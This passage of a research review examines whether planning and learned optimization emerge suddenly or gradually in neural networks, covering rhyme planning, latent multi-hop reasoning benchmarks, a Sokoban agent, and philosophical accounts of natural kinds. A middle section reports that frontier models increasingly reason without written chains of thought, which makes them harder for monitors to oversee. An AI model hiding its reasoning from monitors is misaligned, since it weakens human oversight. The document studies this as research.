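Part of the disagreement comes from these designs. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme in both cases, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed every direct cue to the rhyme, so even a small contribution would show up. Hanna and Ameisen also selected individual features with rules that missed some of the relevant ones, while Maar and colleagues used an average difference in activations, which includes everything that separates the two rhymes.

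The results agree more closely on how far ahead the models prepare. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to the words of the second line. Patching these heads reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect of steering on choices such as "every trick" or "sun and rain". The heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in the 14-billion-weight model that prepared short phrases, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to the openings of children's stories, larger models more often wrote a phrase that led naturally to the feature's word. These plans extend a few words ahead, whereas Claude's "rabbit" influenced the structure of a whole line.

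Most of these experiments changed only a rhyme sound, whereas Claude also represented a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma models from "light" to "night" or the reverse. Because the two words rhyme, this requires control over the word itself. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop at larger model sizes than planning for a rhyme.

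### How the definition moves the threshold

The apparent minimum size for planning therefore depends on what a researcher requires:

| Evidence required | Smallest model that provided it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the last word's activations changes the next rhyme | 1 billion weights | Maar and colleagues |
| Steering towards a noun shifts the choice of article | 1 billion | Maar and colleagues |
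| The second line suggests its own rhyme without the first | 1 billion | Maar and colleagues |
| A represented noun makes the model choose "an" | 4 billion in some cases, 14 billion reliably | Hanna and Ameisen |
| Steering at the line break strongly changes the rhyme | 9 billion (Gemma2) | Maar and colleagues |
| Patching the line break strongly changes the rhyme | 27 billion (Gemma-3) | Ma and Rui |
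| A line written for a new rhyme makes that rhyme easier to reach | None up to 14 billion | Hanna and Ameisen |

Qwen3-14B can be classed as a planner, a partial planner or a non-planner, depending on the experiment. It uses a representation of the upcoming noun to help choose "an", follows a new rhyme when researchers steer the last word, and shows almost no effect at the line break. These findings don't contradict each other. If a plan has to shape the words before it, the experiments on "a" and "an" are the most convincing evidence of planning in models smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they involve looking only one or two words ahead.

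The threshold also depends on the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* used a demanding test on Gemma-2-2B. A feature passed only if it represented a future token and suppressing it early removed that token from the output, changed the next token and changed at least one token in between. No feature passed on the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, so it had apparently improvised the rhyme.

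The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the code "x[1]" near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was active eleven tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and left out the instruction about which element to use. They applied the test to 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved, and identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 were unclear, for instance because the future token already appeared in the prompt or because suppression produced nonsense.

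The researchers then gave the 24 classified tasks to the base model, which had not gone through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. In one failure, it represented both the "2" it needed for the correct formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. It found the correct formula after the researchers suppressed the minus sign. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made the model better at choosing between plans that the base model could already form. Maar and colleagues also found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models, although their base models showed some too. These comparisons cover only the last stage of training, so they do not show when planning first appeared.

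### How sharp the changes are

The line-break effect in Gemma-3 is absent at 1, 4 and 12 billion weights and reaches 67 per cent at 27 billion. This is the clearest apparent case of a sudden onset, but an effect that grew steadily from 13 to 27 billion would produce the same numbers, because there is no Gemma-3 model between the last two sizes. Each model was also trained only once. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, networks of the same size could succeed or fail depending on the random seed, and nobody knows whether a second Gemma-3-12B would use the line break.

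Something about a model's architecture or training data must matter as well as its size, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Ma and Rui could not identify what it is. Combined with Jacopin's result for Gemma 2 2B, their findings would put the change between 2 and 9 billion weights in Gemma 2 and between 12 and 27 billion in Gemma 3.

Their analysis of Gemma-3-27B also shows how a mechanism could develop gradually and still produce a sudden jump in patching results. They ranked attention heads by how strongly each connects the line break to the last word of the first line, then patched the highest-ranked heads together. Patching one, two or three heads had almost no effect on the rhyme, but patching five redirected it 46 per cent of the time. If a smaller model had developed only three of these heads, researchers who patched the line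 break might conclude that it had none of the mechanism.

Other measures in the same families change more evenly. In Qwen3, the effect of patching the last word rises at every size, from 1 to 76 per cent, though this is partly because the smallest models rarely rhyme. The results on choosing between "a" and "an" combine a smooth trend with a threshold. Suppose "an" is correct, and its probability is 30 per cent in one model, 45 in the next and 60 in the largest, with "a" accounting for the rest. If each model always writes the likelier article, the first two will fail and the third will succeed. Hanna and Ameisen saw intermediate success rates at 4 and 8 billion weights because some sentences cross this threshold before others. Their interventions revealed a mechanism even in sentences that had not yet crossed it.

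Comparisons between models also depend on the tools. Jacopin reports that the vectors produced by Maar and colleagues' method can be about ten times as long in one model as in another, so multiplying them all by 1.5 makes the intervention stronger in some models than in others. The features that approximate a model's computation also vary in quality. In his experiments, the measured effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude between sets of features, and swapping a single injected feature could change it by four orders of magnitude. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights responded more strongly than one with 1.7 billion, though both effects were too small to alter the text.

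Hanna and Ameisen doubt that planning is a single ability with one starting point. They found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and suggest that models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with common tasks where planning reduces the loss the most. Planning probably takes more capacity to learn than simpler ways of predicting text, so small models have little left for it. Ordinary training also rewards planning less, because a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct article before it has to predict "accountant". Bachmann and Nagarajan made the same argument about the nodes of a route. If so, each kind of planning could appear abruptly in a particular family of models, while the number of situations in which models plan grows gradually with size.

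## Reasoning without written steps in frontier models

Experiments like those on rhymes and articles require access to a model's activations, which the developers of the most capable models seldom give outsiders. Researchers therefore study these models mostly through their behaviour. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To find out what a model can do without one, researchers ask it a question that takes several steps and accept only an immediate answer.

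*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that immediately answers "radon" has either memorized the combination or worked out Tesla's age in its activations.

Such a model has reasoned but has not necessarily planned, because the number 86 is an intermediate result on the way to the present answer, not a future action or a later word. A model that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming has planned with hardly any reasoning. Immediate-answer tests measure how many dependent steps a model can complete internally, and planning may need the same capacity, as it does on star graphs. On a difficult mathematics problem, a model might even search by trying several approaches and selecting one, but a correct answer is not enough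 to tell whether it did.

There is also evidence that models can reason at length without a long plan. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed the activations of language models on a range of tasks to see how much of the coming chain of thought the models had already prepared. They found that the models mostly moved from one step to the next, without a precise plan for the whole solution. However, a probe can miss a plan that the activations represent in an unexpected form.

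### Chains of facts

Each fact a model has to look up in such a question is called a hop, so the Tesla question has two. Greenblatt built a set of questions with two, three or four hops. Most start from a number N, such as a person's age at death or an element's atomic number. The model then has to find, for instance, the Nth US state to join the union, and sometimes that state's motto or flower.

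Greenblatt limited lucky guesses by making sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. The questions also combine facts that rarely appear together in text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8 per cent of them correctly when it could reason in writing, and it knew the individual facts 99.7 per cent of the time. Its failures without written reasoning must therefore come mainly from difficulty combining the facts, rather than from not knowing them.

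These are some of the results for immediate answers:

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | – | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | – | 60% | 34% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 after the question. It contains no information about the answer, but each extra token gives the network more activations to compute with. It does not lengthen the chain of layers between question and answer, so it allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. In the Claude models, accuracy on two-hop questions rose smoothly as Greenblatt added filler or repeated the question.

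The steep rise on three-hop questions comes largely from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier example of a ten-step plan. If a model makes each link between one fact and the next with probability q, it should answer a share q of two-hop questions and q² of three-hop questions. With filler, this predicts three-hop scores of 10 per cent for Opus 4 and 36 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, close to the actual 7 and 34 per cent.

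The same formula fails at four hops. It predicts about 22 per cent accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, yet every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. The four-hop questions may contain harder links, or the models may run out of layers in which to recall another fact.

Recalling facts from the weights evidently makes the chain harder to complete, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the failure. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need, so that it could look them up in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and over 75 per cent of the four-hop ones.

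Whether a model can combine facts without written steps also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, that researchers fine-tuned on invented facts so that the models could not have memorized the combinations. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. These two experiments would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the models can do two-hop reasoning.

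Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so the ability did not improve with every release. The gap between models also depends on the questions used. Restricting the two-hop questions to a subset about better-known facts raised Opus 4's score from 31 to 52 per cent and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60 to 53. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling award winners, which this subset leaves out. If so, much of the apparent advance from Opus 4 to Gemini 3 Pro reflects better recall rather than better reasoning.

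Undisclosed reasoning may also have inflated the Gemini scores. Users cannot switch off the model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply to make it answer at once, and marked a response wrong if any reasoning was returned with it. He put the chance that undisclosed reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 per cent.

### The length of problems

A more general measure is the time a person would need to solve a problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, applies this measure to mathematics problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The highest figure for models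 AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of the time the models took.

The increase from 6 to 40 minutes is nearly sevenfold, or 2.7 doublings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), the technical report behind the findings, reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than expected. But no tested model fell between the two figures, so the increase could have been a sudden jump or several smaller steps that AISI did not observe.

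Another way to look for a jump is to compare unwritten reasoning with progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of that progress is perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

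In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture and later training affect what models can do without a chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without one. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. The researchers expect it to keep growing as developers scale up their models.

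A plausible reason for the connection is that written text often leaves out steps, as when an article gives a total without showing the addition, so a model can predict such text better if it computes the missing steps internally. However, successive models differ in much more than perplexity, so a correlation across them does not establish the cause.

The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers more evidence and also finds a strong correlation. An AI-written digest of the post, Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), reports a straight-line relationship, which, according to the post, implies exponential growth in unwritten reasoning. It puts the limit for an internal OpenAI model at tasks of about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) and projects hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend continues.

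GPT-6 Astra, however, does not fit the earlier trend. According to the same digest, it scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line through the models before it on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above on another. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its own trend line, which makes the model look on trend.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Four models, equally spaced on a scale of pretraining progress, can handle problems of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and a fifth, one step further along, can handle 40. With time on a logarithmic scale, a line through the first four predicts 16 minutes for the fifth, and its actual result is 2.5 times that. A line fitted to all five predicts about 28 minutes, and the actual result is only 1.4 times that.

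Astra's design most likely explains its position. draganover notes that the model is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. These repetitions allow a longer chain of dependent steps, as the extra ticks do for the Sokoban agent. In that case, the jump between releases would come from an engineering decision and would provide little evidence about whether the ability appears suddenly as a network trains.

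### Single tasks beneath a smooth trend

A smooth trend over releases can easily hide sharp changes on single tasks. Researchers often summarize a model by its time horizon, the length of problem that it solves half the time. (This is a different quantity from the planning horizon, which counts steps.) A common way to model success on a problem of length t, for a model with time horizon h, is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

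where β determines how quickly success falls off as problems get longer. For a problem that takes a person 20 minutes, this gives:

| Model's time horizon | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 0.4% |
| 10 minutes | 33% | 6% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 67% | 94% |
| 80 minutes | 80% | 99.6% |

The time horizon doubles steadily in both cases, but in the last column the model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within two doublings. Averaging over many problems can hide even sharper changes, as with the skill units of Michaud and colleagues.

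Greenblatt's results include a case of this kind. In 2023, Leo Gao had predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing. One of his test questions asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead. Greenblatt put this question to the models many times and also wrote a set of similar questions:

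| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two facts, average over many questions | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Naming the element with that number, average | 7.3% | 36.0% |
| Gao's question about element 82 | 0% | 80% |

The two models are almost equally good at adding facts, but they differ when they have to use the sum to look up something else. Opus 4.5 failed Gao's question all 128 times, so its true success rate with that prompt is very probably below 2.5 per cent. Someone who followed only this question would see the ability appear suddenly, while the average success rate over similar questions rises from 7 to 36 per cent.

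Yet the two models come from different companies, so they are not successive stages of one development. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered Gao's question correctly only 20 per cent of the time. A single network can therefore answer this question correctly some of the time, and a modest amount of extra computation moves it most of the way to consistent success.

Scoring only exact answers also hides intermediate levels of ability. When Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro to recall and add six numbers at once, such as ages at death and atomic numbers, 75 per cent of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, and the median total was 288. So it must usually have recalled and added most of the numbers. Its wrong answers tended to be too low, especially with three or four numbers, perhaps because it sometimes skipped one.

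Developers could measure how suddenly a model becomes able to answer a particular question by testing closely spaced checkpoints of that model on the same questions and recording the probability of each correct answer separately.

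## What different definitions of an optimizer say about these networks

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call their Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Whether they are right, and whether the agent became one suddenly, depends on the definition. Some researchers define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, others by the results it achieves or by how well it recovers from disturbances.

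### A search guided by an objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. What the system achieves is irrelevant, so a bottle cap doesn't qualify just because it keeps water in a bottle. It runs no search, and the only optimizer involved is its designer. They give TreeQN as an example of a network that qualifies. This game-playing agent builds a tree of possible futures in its activations to estimate the value of each action. TreeQN's designers built in the tree search, but Hubinger and colleagues thought that training might produce a similar algorithm in an ordinary network.

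This definition classifies a network as either an optimizer or not. If we apply it to the checkpoints of one training run, there has to be a first checkpoint that qualifies. The onset will therefore look sudden even if the network changes slowly, as it would with any yes-or-no label.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses the definition, contrasting a mesa-optimizer, which might search for a good answer by planning, with a model that memorizes a good output for each situation. Many trained networks fit neither description. For example, the transformer that navigates Manhattan with a goal compass has not memorized its routes and does not search for them.

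### Is the search definition too narrow?

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* pointed out that people seldom search explicitly. They would therefore fail the test, even though they are supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, trained by evolution. One can reply that Hubinger and colleagues claim only that human behaviour does not consist entirely of heuristics, so someone who acts mostly from habit and occasionally compares plans would still qualify. But then a network that searches in one position out of a thousand also qualifies, and the useful question is how often it searches, which is a matter of degree.

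Abram Demski raises a different objection in *Selection vs Control*. A guided missile can represent its target and model where it is going, yet calculate its course from a formula without trying out alternatives. Under the search definition, such a missile has no goal. A trained system like this could pursue the wrong target very effectively, although it could not explicitly plan to deceive. Plants also fail to meet the definition, even though they achieve complicated things in complicated environments.

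One argument for the narrow definition is that a system that searches can find methods it was never rewarded for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of humans building computers, which is entirely new in evolutionary terms. They also assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If search isn't necessary, the missile is a serious counterexample to the narrow definition.

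For some purposes the definition is too broad. Taufeeque and colleagues cite von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that transformers optimize internally when they fit a linear formula to examples in their input. Such a network may satisfy the definition, but it isn't acting towards a goal in any environment. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore make the more specific claim that the Sokoban agent is an "agentic" mesa-optimizer.

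### Counting bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) ignores the algorithm and measures how unlikely the result is. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which could simply be that every outcome is equally likely. The score is

bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome in the best 1/1024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits, and every further bit halves the size of the target.

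Suppose a Sokoban level has 30 open squares. There are 27,405 ways to place four identical boxes on them. If we rank these by the number of boxes on targets and treat them as equally likely, the scores are:

| Boxes on targets | Arrangements at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27,405 | 0 |
| 1 | 12,455 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2,055 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 105 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 14.7 |

A quantity like this can rise suddenly as well as gradually. Placing the first box adds 1.1 bits and placing the last adds 6.7, so an agent's score on this level will jump when it learns to place the last box. An average over many levels would hide such jumps. If every medium level were like the one above and every failure left three boxes on targets, the rise in the agent's success rate from 47.9 to 76.6 per cent would increase its average score only from 11.2 to 13.2 bits.

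Using random play as the baseline would also change all of these scores, because random pushes often trap boxes against walls. Commenters on the post objected that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts a process needs. It also doesn't depend on how the process works, so a lookup table that solves the level gets the same 14.7 bits as a planner.

Yudkowsky has a separate test for whether to describe something as an optimizer at all. Assuming that a system has preferences complicates our description of it, so the assumption has to improve our predictions enough to justify the added complexity. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to doesn't help us predict anything more. During training, the predictive benefit of treating a network as an optimizer could grow steadily until it outweighs the added complexity. The network would then start to count as an optimizer without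 having changed suddenly.

### Robust movement towards a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization as a property of a whole physical system, including both the agent and whatever it acts on. The system is optimizing if it tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if disturbed on the way. One example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it will still arrive at the right answer. Billiard balls don't behave like this, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

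A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition weakly, because it recovers from a push but a barrier will stop it. If a robot lifts the ball over barriers, the system can recover from many more disturbances. Flint concludes that the difference between systems that optimize and those that do not is "not a binary distinction but a continuous gradient". The bottle cap still does not meet the definition, because a water molecule that ends up outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

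For the Sokoban agent, the system is the agent together with the board, and the target configurations are those with every box on a target. The agent recovers from some disturbances. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to follow a poor plan and then stopped intervening, it usually worked out a better one and followed it. It also found new routes when Bush and colleagues added walls. But once a box is stuck in a corner away from any target, the agent can never finish the level, so the system has left the basin of attraction and Flint would say that the optimizing system has died.

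The agent therefore qualifies, whether or not it searches. Under Flint's definition, we would expect a gradual onset, with the agent solving levels from more starting positions and recovering from more disturbances as it trains. But the basin can still expand abruptly in one direction, for example if gradually strengthening connections suddenly let the agent solve zigzag boards of a particular size.

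Flint also proposes measuring how easily a tiny change can give a system a different target. Editing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to another place, but no small push will make a ball roll to the top of a hill and stay there. Bush and colleagues did not test this with their route edits, because they counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level. A small edit that made the agent reliably deliver boxes to non-target squares would be better evidence of a separate, adjustable objective.

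### Selecting among options and steering along one path

Demski proposes dividing optimizers into selection processes and control processes. A selection process tries out options, receives feedback on each and is judged only on its final choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every step counts. The two are often nested. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it cannot take back a move, but it selects each move after examining many. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like before they combine the two in this way.

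The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. If evaluating each option takes more resources, a selection process can try fewer options and must rely more on choosing well the first time, as a controller does. Demski also considers whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two types of system. In that case, it would make little sense to look for the moment when a network turns from a controller into a selector.

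The Sokoban agent is a controller, since many of its pushes are irreversible. Its internal planning is more like selection, because the network can extend a route and then erase it without moving any boxes. But when the agent walks in circles to gain time for planning, it loses some reward.

On this view, control and selection can begin at different times. Control could develop first and gradually, as the agent becomes better at getting boxes onto targets. Selection would begin later, once the network can represent alternative routes and choose between them. As one commenter pointed out, selection can also occur without effective control, because a system that searches a mistaken model of the world may not achieve anything in the real one. For example, an agent that misread the position of a wall could select the best plan for the board it represents and still fail to solve the level.

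### Does the Sokoban agent compare plans by value?

Of the four definitions, only the search definition leaves serious doubt about whether the agent is an optimizer. The network can represent two routes for a box and suppress one of them, so it generates alternatives and selects between them. It is still unclear whether it evaluates them against an objective.

In training, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. A planner that compared routes by expected reward would therefore choose the shorter of two otherwise equal routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of complete, the network chose the longer one, although its six extra pushes would reduce the reward by 0.6 points.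 When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two, the network chose the shorter.

If the strength of a route's activations is a learned value, as Taufeeque and colleagues argue, the network compares plans by an objective of its own and is a mesa-optimizer. But the result is also consistent with the network keeping whichever route connects first, or whichever connects more strongly if both connect at the same time. The network could do this without estimating how good either plan is.

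The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no such estimates for separate plans, even with probes that read the activations at a single square. These probes explained between 41 and 79 per cent of the variation in the agent's overall reward estimate. The number of thinking steps the agent needed on a level was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This second result is weaker evidence against search than the first, because a network could search very differently from A*.

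A better test would use two routes that are equally long and equally close to completion, one of which would trap another box. If the network consistently rejected the trapping route because it trapped the box, even when that route's activations began slightly stronger, it would be comparing plans by their consequences. If it kept whichever route began stronger, the race would be the better explanation. Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether a preference built into the weights that extend routes would be explicit enough.

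Even if the agent does meet the definition, the parts of its search could have developed gradually. In an appendix to their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the competition between routes across checkpoints. They measured the average weight s that connects the channel for each direction to itself, and the average weight c between channels for different directions. When s is positive and c is negative, each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others. They combined the two as

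(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

This index rose from about −1 early in training to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through the run. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a rapid phase transition.

However, the index equals +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, no matter how small they are. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same result as the finished network's weights of about 0.5 and −0.2. Both averages were close to zero for the first 10 million steps, and both kept growing in size long after the index reached its maximum. The index shows when the weights acquired the right signs, but not when the competition became strong enough to affect the agent's play.

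This part of the search was in place by 19 million steps if the right signs are enough, but it could have appeared later if the competition must also determine which way the agent pushes a box. To find out when, researchers would have to remove the connections between channels at successive checkpoints, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in the finished network, and see when this first changes the agent's choices.

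## Whether a sudden or gradual start is evidence about kinds

Suppose researchers found in that experiment that the competition between channels began to control the agent's pushes within a few hundred updates. Some people would take this as a sign that learned optimizers are a distinct kind of system. If the change instead took half of the training run, others would conclude that optimizers lie on a continuous scale. Whether either conclusion is justified depends on what makes something a kind.

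Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects something about the world and not only the interests of the people sorting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives "footwear under $100" as an example of an artificial kind, since it reflects a shopper's budget. Natural kinds also support predictions. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, points out that anyone who knows a sample is gold can infer its melting point (1,337 kelvin) and density (19.3 grams per cubic centimetre). Little follows from knowing that something is dirt, which may be sand, oil or soot. If learned optimizers were a natural kind, researchers could study a Sokoban agent and expect some of their findings to hold for a language model that also met the definition.

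### Three accounts of natural kinds

Essentialists hold that the members of a kind share an essence, a set of intrinsic properties that only they have and that explains their other common properties. Hydrogen's essence is its atomic structure, with a single proton in the nucleus. Essentialists also require kinds to be discrete. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Ellis argued that if one kind shaded smoothly into another, people would have to draw a line that does not exist in nature.

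On the standard version of this account, a thing's history does not affect what kind it is, so a gold atom made in a laboratory is the same element as one made in a star. Some essentialists also accept relational essences, such as descent from a particular ancestor. But things that share an ancestor may not be very alike. Siberian huskies and Border collies have common ancestors, yet huskies have coats suited to the cold and Border collies cope well with heat.

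Richard Boyd proposed a looser account for kinds such as biological species, which have no trait that all their members share and all other organisms lack. He held that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species resemble one another because they interbreed, have common ancestors and live in similar surroundings, but any one of them may lack a typical trait, and the species need not have a sharp boundary. Matthew Slater later dropped the mechanism and required only that the cluster be stable enough that some of its properties reliably indicate the others. History can matter on Boyd's account because common ancestry is one of the mechanisms, but the account does not depend on how quickly the cluster formed.

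Khalidi also dropped the single mechanism but kept the emphasis on causes. He thinks a kind has core properties that, under suitable conditions, cause many others. In a diagram of causes and effects, the kind is a node with many arrows leading out of it. Gold's core properties are its atomic number, 79, and a mass number within a narrow range. Together they cause its colour, density and melting point. Khalidi also imagines a factory that makes useless plastic widgets, all with the same mass and length. These properties don't cause one another or anything else, so widgets are a poor candidate for a natural kind.

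This account allows degrees of naturalness. Some kinds have more derivative properties than others, and some have stricter causal links. Electrons have few properties beyond their charge, mass and spin, but these go together almost without exception. Tigers have many, but the causal links are looser, since many changes in their surroundings can stop them from hunting. The boundaries between kinds can also be fuzzy. Khalidi cites the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who remarked that we can speak of distinct forests on two hills even if scattered trees grow on the plain between them.

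Khalidi recognizes kinds defined by their history, such as meteorites and sedimentary rocks. Membership in these kinds depends on which process produced the object, not on how long it took. Lava can solidify within days, while a deep body of magma can take many thousands of years, but both become igneous rock. The speed matters only through its effects, such as the larger crystals that grow during slow cooling.

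None of these philosophers discusses planning in trained networks, so applying their accounts to it is an extrapolation. Onset would matter most to an essentialist. If a network passed through a long series of states, each slightly closer to being an optimizer than the last, then optimizers could not be an essentialist kind. They could still be a kind on the other two accounts if their properties clustered or had a common core. A sudden onset would not be enough to show that optimizers are a kind on any of the three accounts, because it would not reveal an essence, a cluster or a core.

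### Why a sudden start does not establish a kind

Water is a familiar case of an abrupt change. At ordinary pressure it boils at 100°C, and its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. During boiling there is a mixture of liquid and vapour, but no water of intermediate density. Yet it is possible to turn the liquid into vapour without boiling it. The boundary between them ends at a critical point, at about 374°C and 218 atmospheres, and a physicist can go around it:

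1. Compress cold water to 250 atmospheres.
2. Heat it to 400°C at that pressure.
3. Lower the pressure to one atmosphere at that temperature.

The result is steam, and the density has passed through every intermediate value. Liquid can therefore turn into vapour abruptly or continuously, depending on the path. The two could still be kinds, since Khalidi's account permits intermediate cases, but an abrupt change is not enough to establish a gap between two kinds.

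Planning ability similarly depends on the path. It appeared abruptly in networks trained on star graphs, but performance improved more gradually when the graphs were small trees.

In one respect, trained networks are even easier to connect than liquid and vapour. If two networks have the same architecture and weights W₀ and W₁, a researcher can build any mixture of them,

W = (1 − a)W₀ + aW₁

by choosing a value of a between 0 and 1. Many of the mixtures may perform badly, but there is no gap in the weights themselves between networks that plan and networks that do not. If planners are a separate kind, the separation has to lie in what the networks compute.

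Skills that involve no planning often appear suddenly too, including adding numbers modulo 113, finding the relevant bits in a string and continuing a repeated sequence. If each of these skills also marked a natural kind, so that modular adders were one, belonging to a kind would imply very little. A sudden onset of planning would then give no reason to expect planners to have further properties in common. The question about learned optimizers is interesting because planners might share such properties.

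### Why a gradual start does not establish a spectrum

New species can form gradually. Suppose a mountain range divides a population of frogs, and the two halves slowly become different. At first almost all matings between the halves would produce fertile offspring, much later only some would, and eventually none would. The frogs would then be two species, even though there may have been no generation in which a new species suddenly appeared.

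One weakness of the example is that it assumes species are kinds. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* notes that most biologists and philosophers regard species as individuals. On that view, a species is a single evolving lineage, with organisms as its parts rather than its members. The paper, however, defends treating species as kinds in Boyd's sense and rejects the objection that kinds cannot evolve.

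Radioactive decay avoids this dispute, because chemical elements are the essentialists' standard example of natural kinds. Half of the atoms in a lump of uranium-238 decay in about 4.5 billion years, and nearly all of them eventually become lead. The lump's composition changes slowly, but whenever an atom becomes a different element, it does so in a single jump. So even on the strictest account of kinds, a whole can change gradually while its parts switch from one kind to another.

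The same could happen in a network. Suppose it encounters 100 types of position, and researchers measure its lookahead by how often patching a future step changes its move. For every type, the figure starts at 2 per cent and at some point jumps to 95 per cent. One type switches every 1,000 training steps, so after n types have switched, the average is

2 + 0.93n per cent

Now compare this with a network in which all 100 types improve together at a constant rate:

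| Training steps | Average lookahead in both networks | Types scoring 10–90%, switching network | Types scoring 10–90%, evenly improving network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0 | 100 |
| 25,000 | 25% | 0 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 49% | 0 | 100 |
| 75,000 | 72% | 0 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The two networks have the same average throughout, so a smooth average cannot rule out sharp switches. To tell the networks apart, researchers would have to look at each type separately, as Michaud and colleagues did with parity puzzles.

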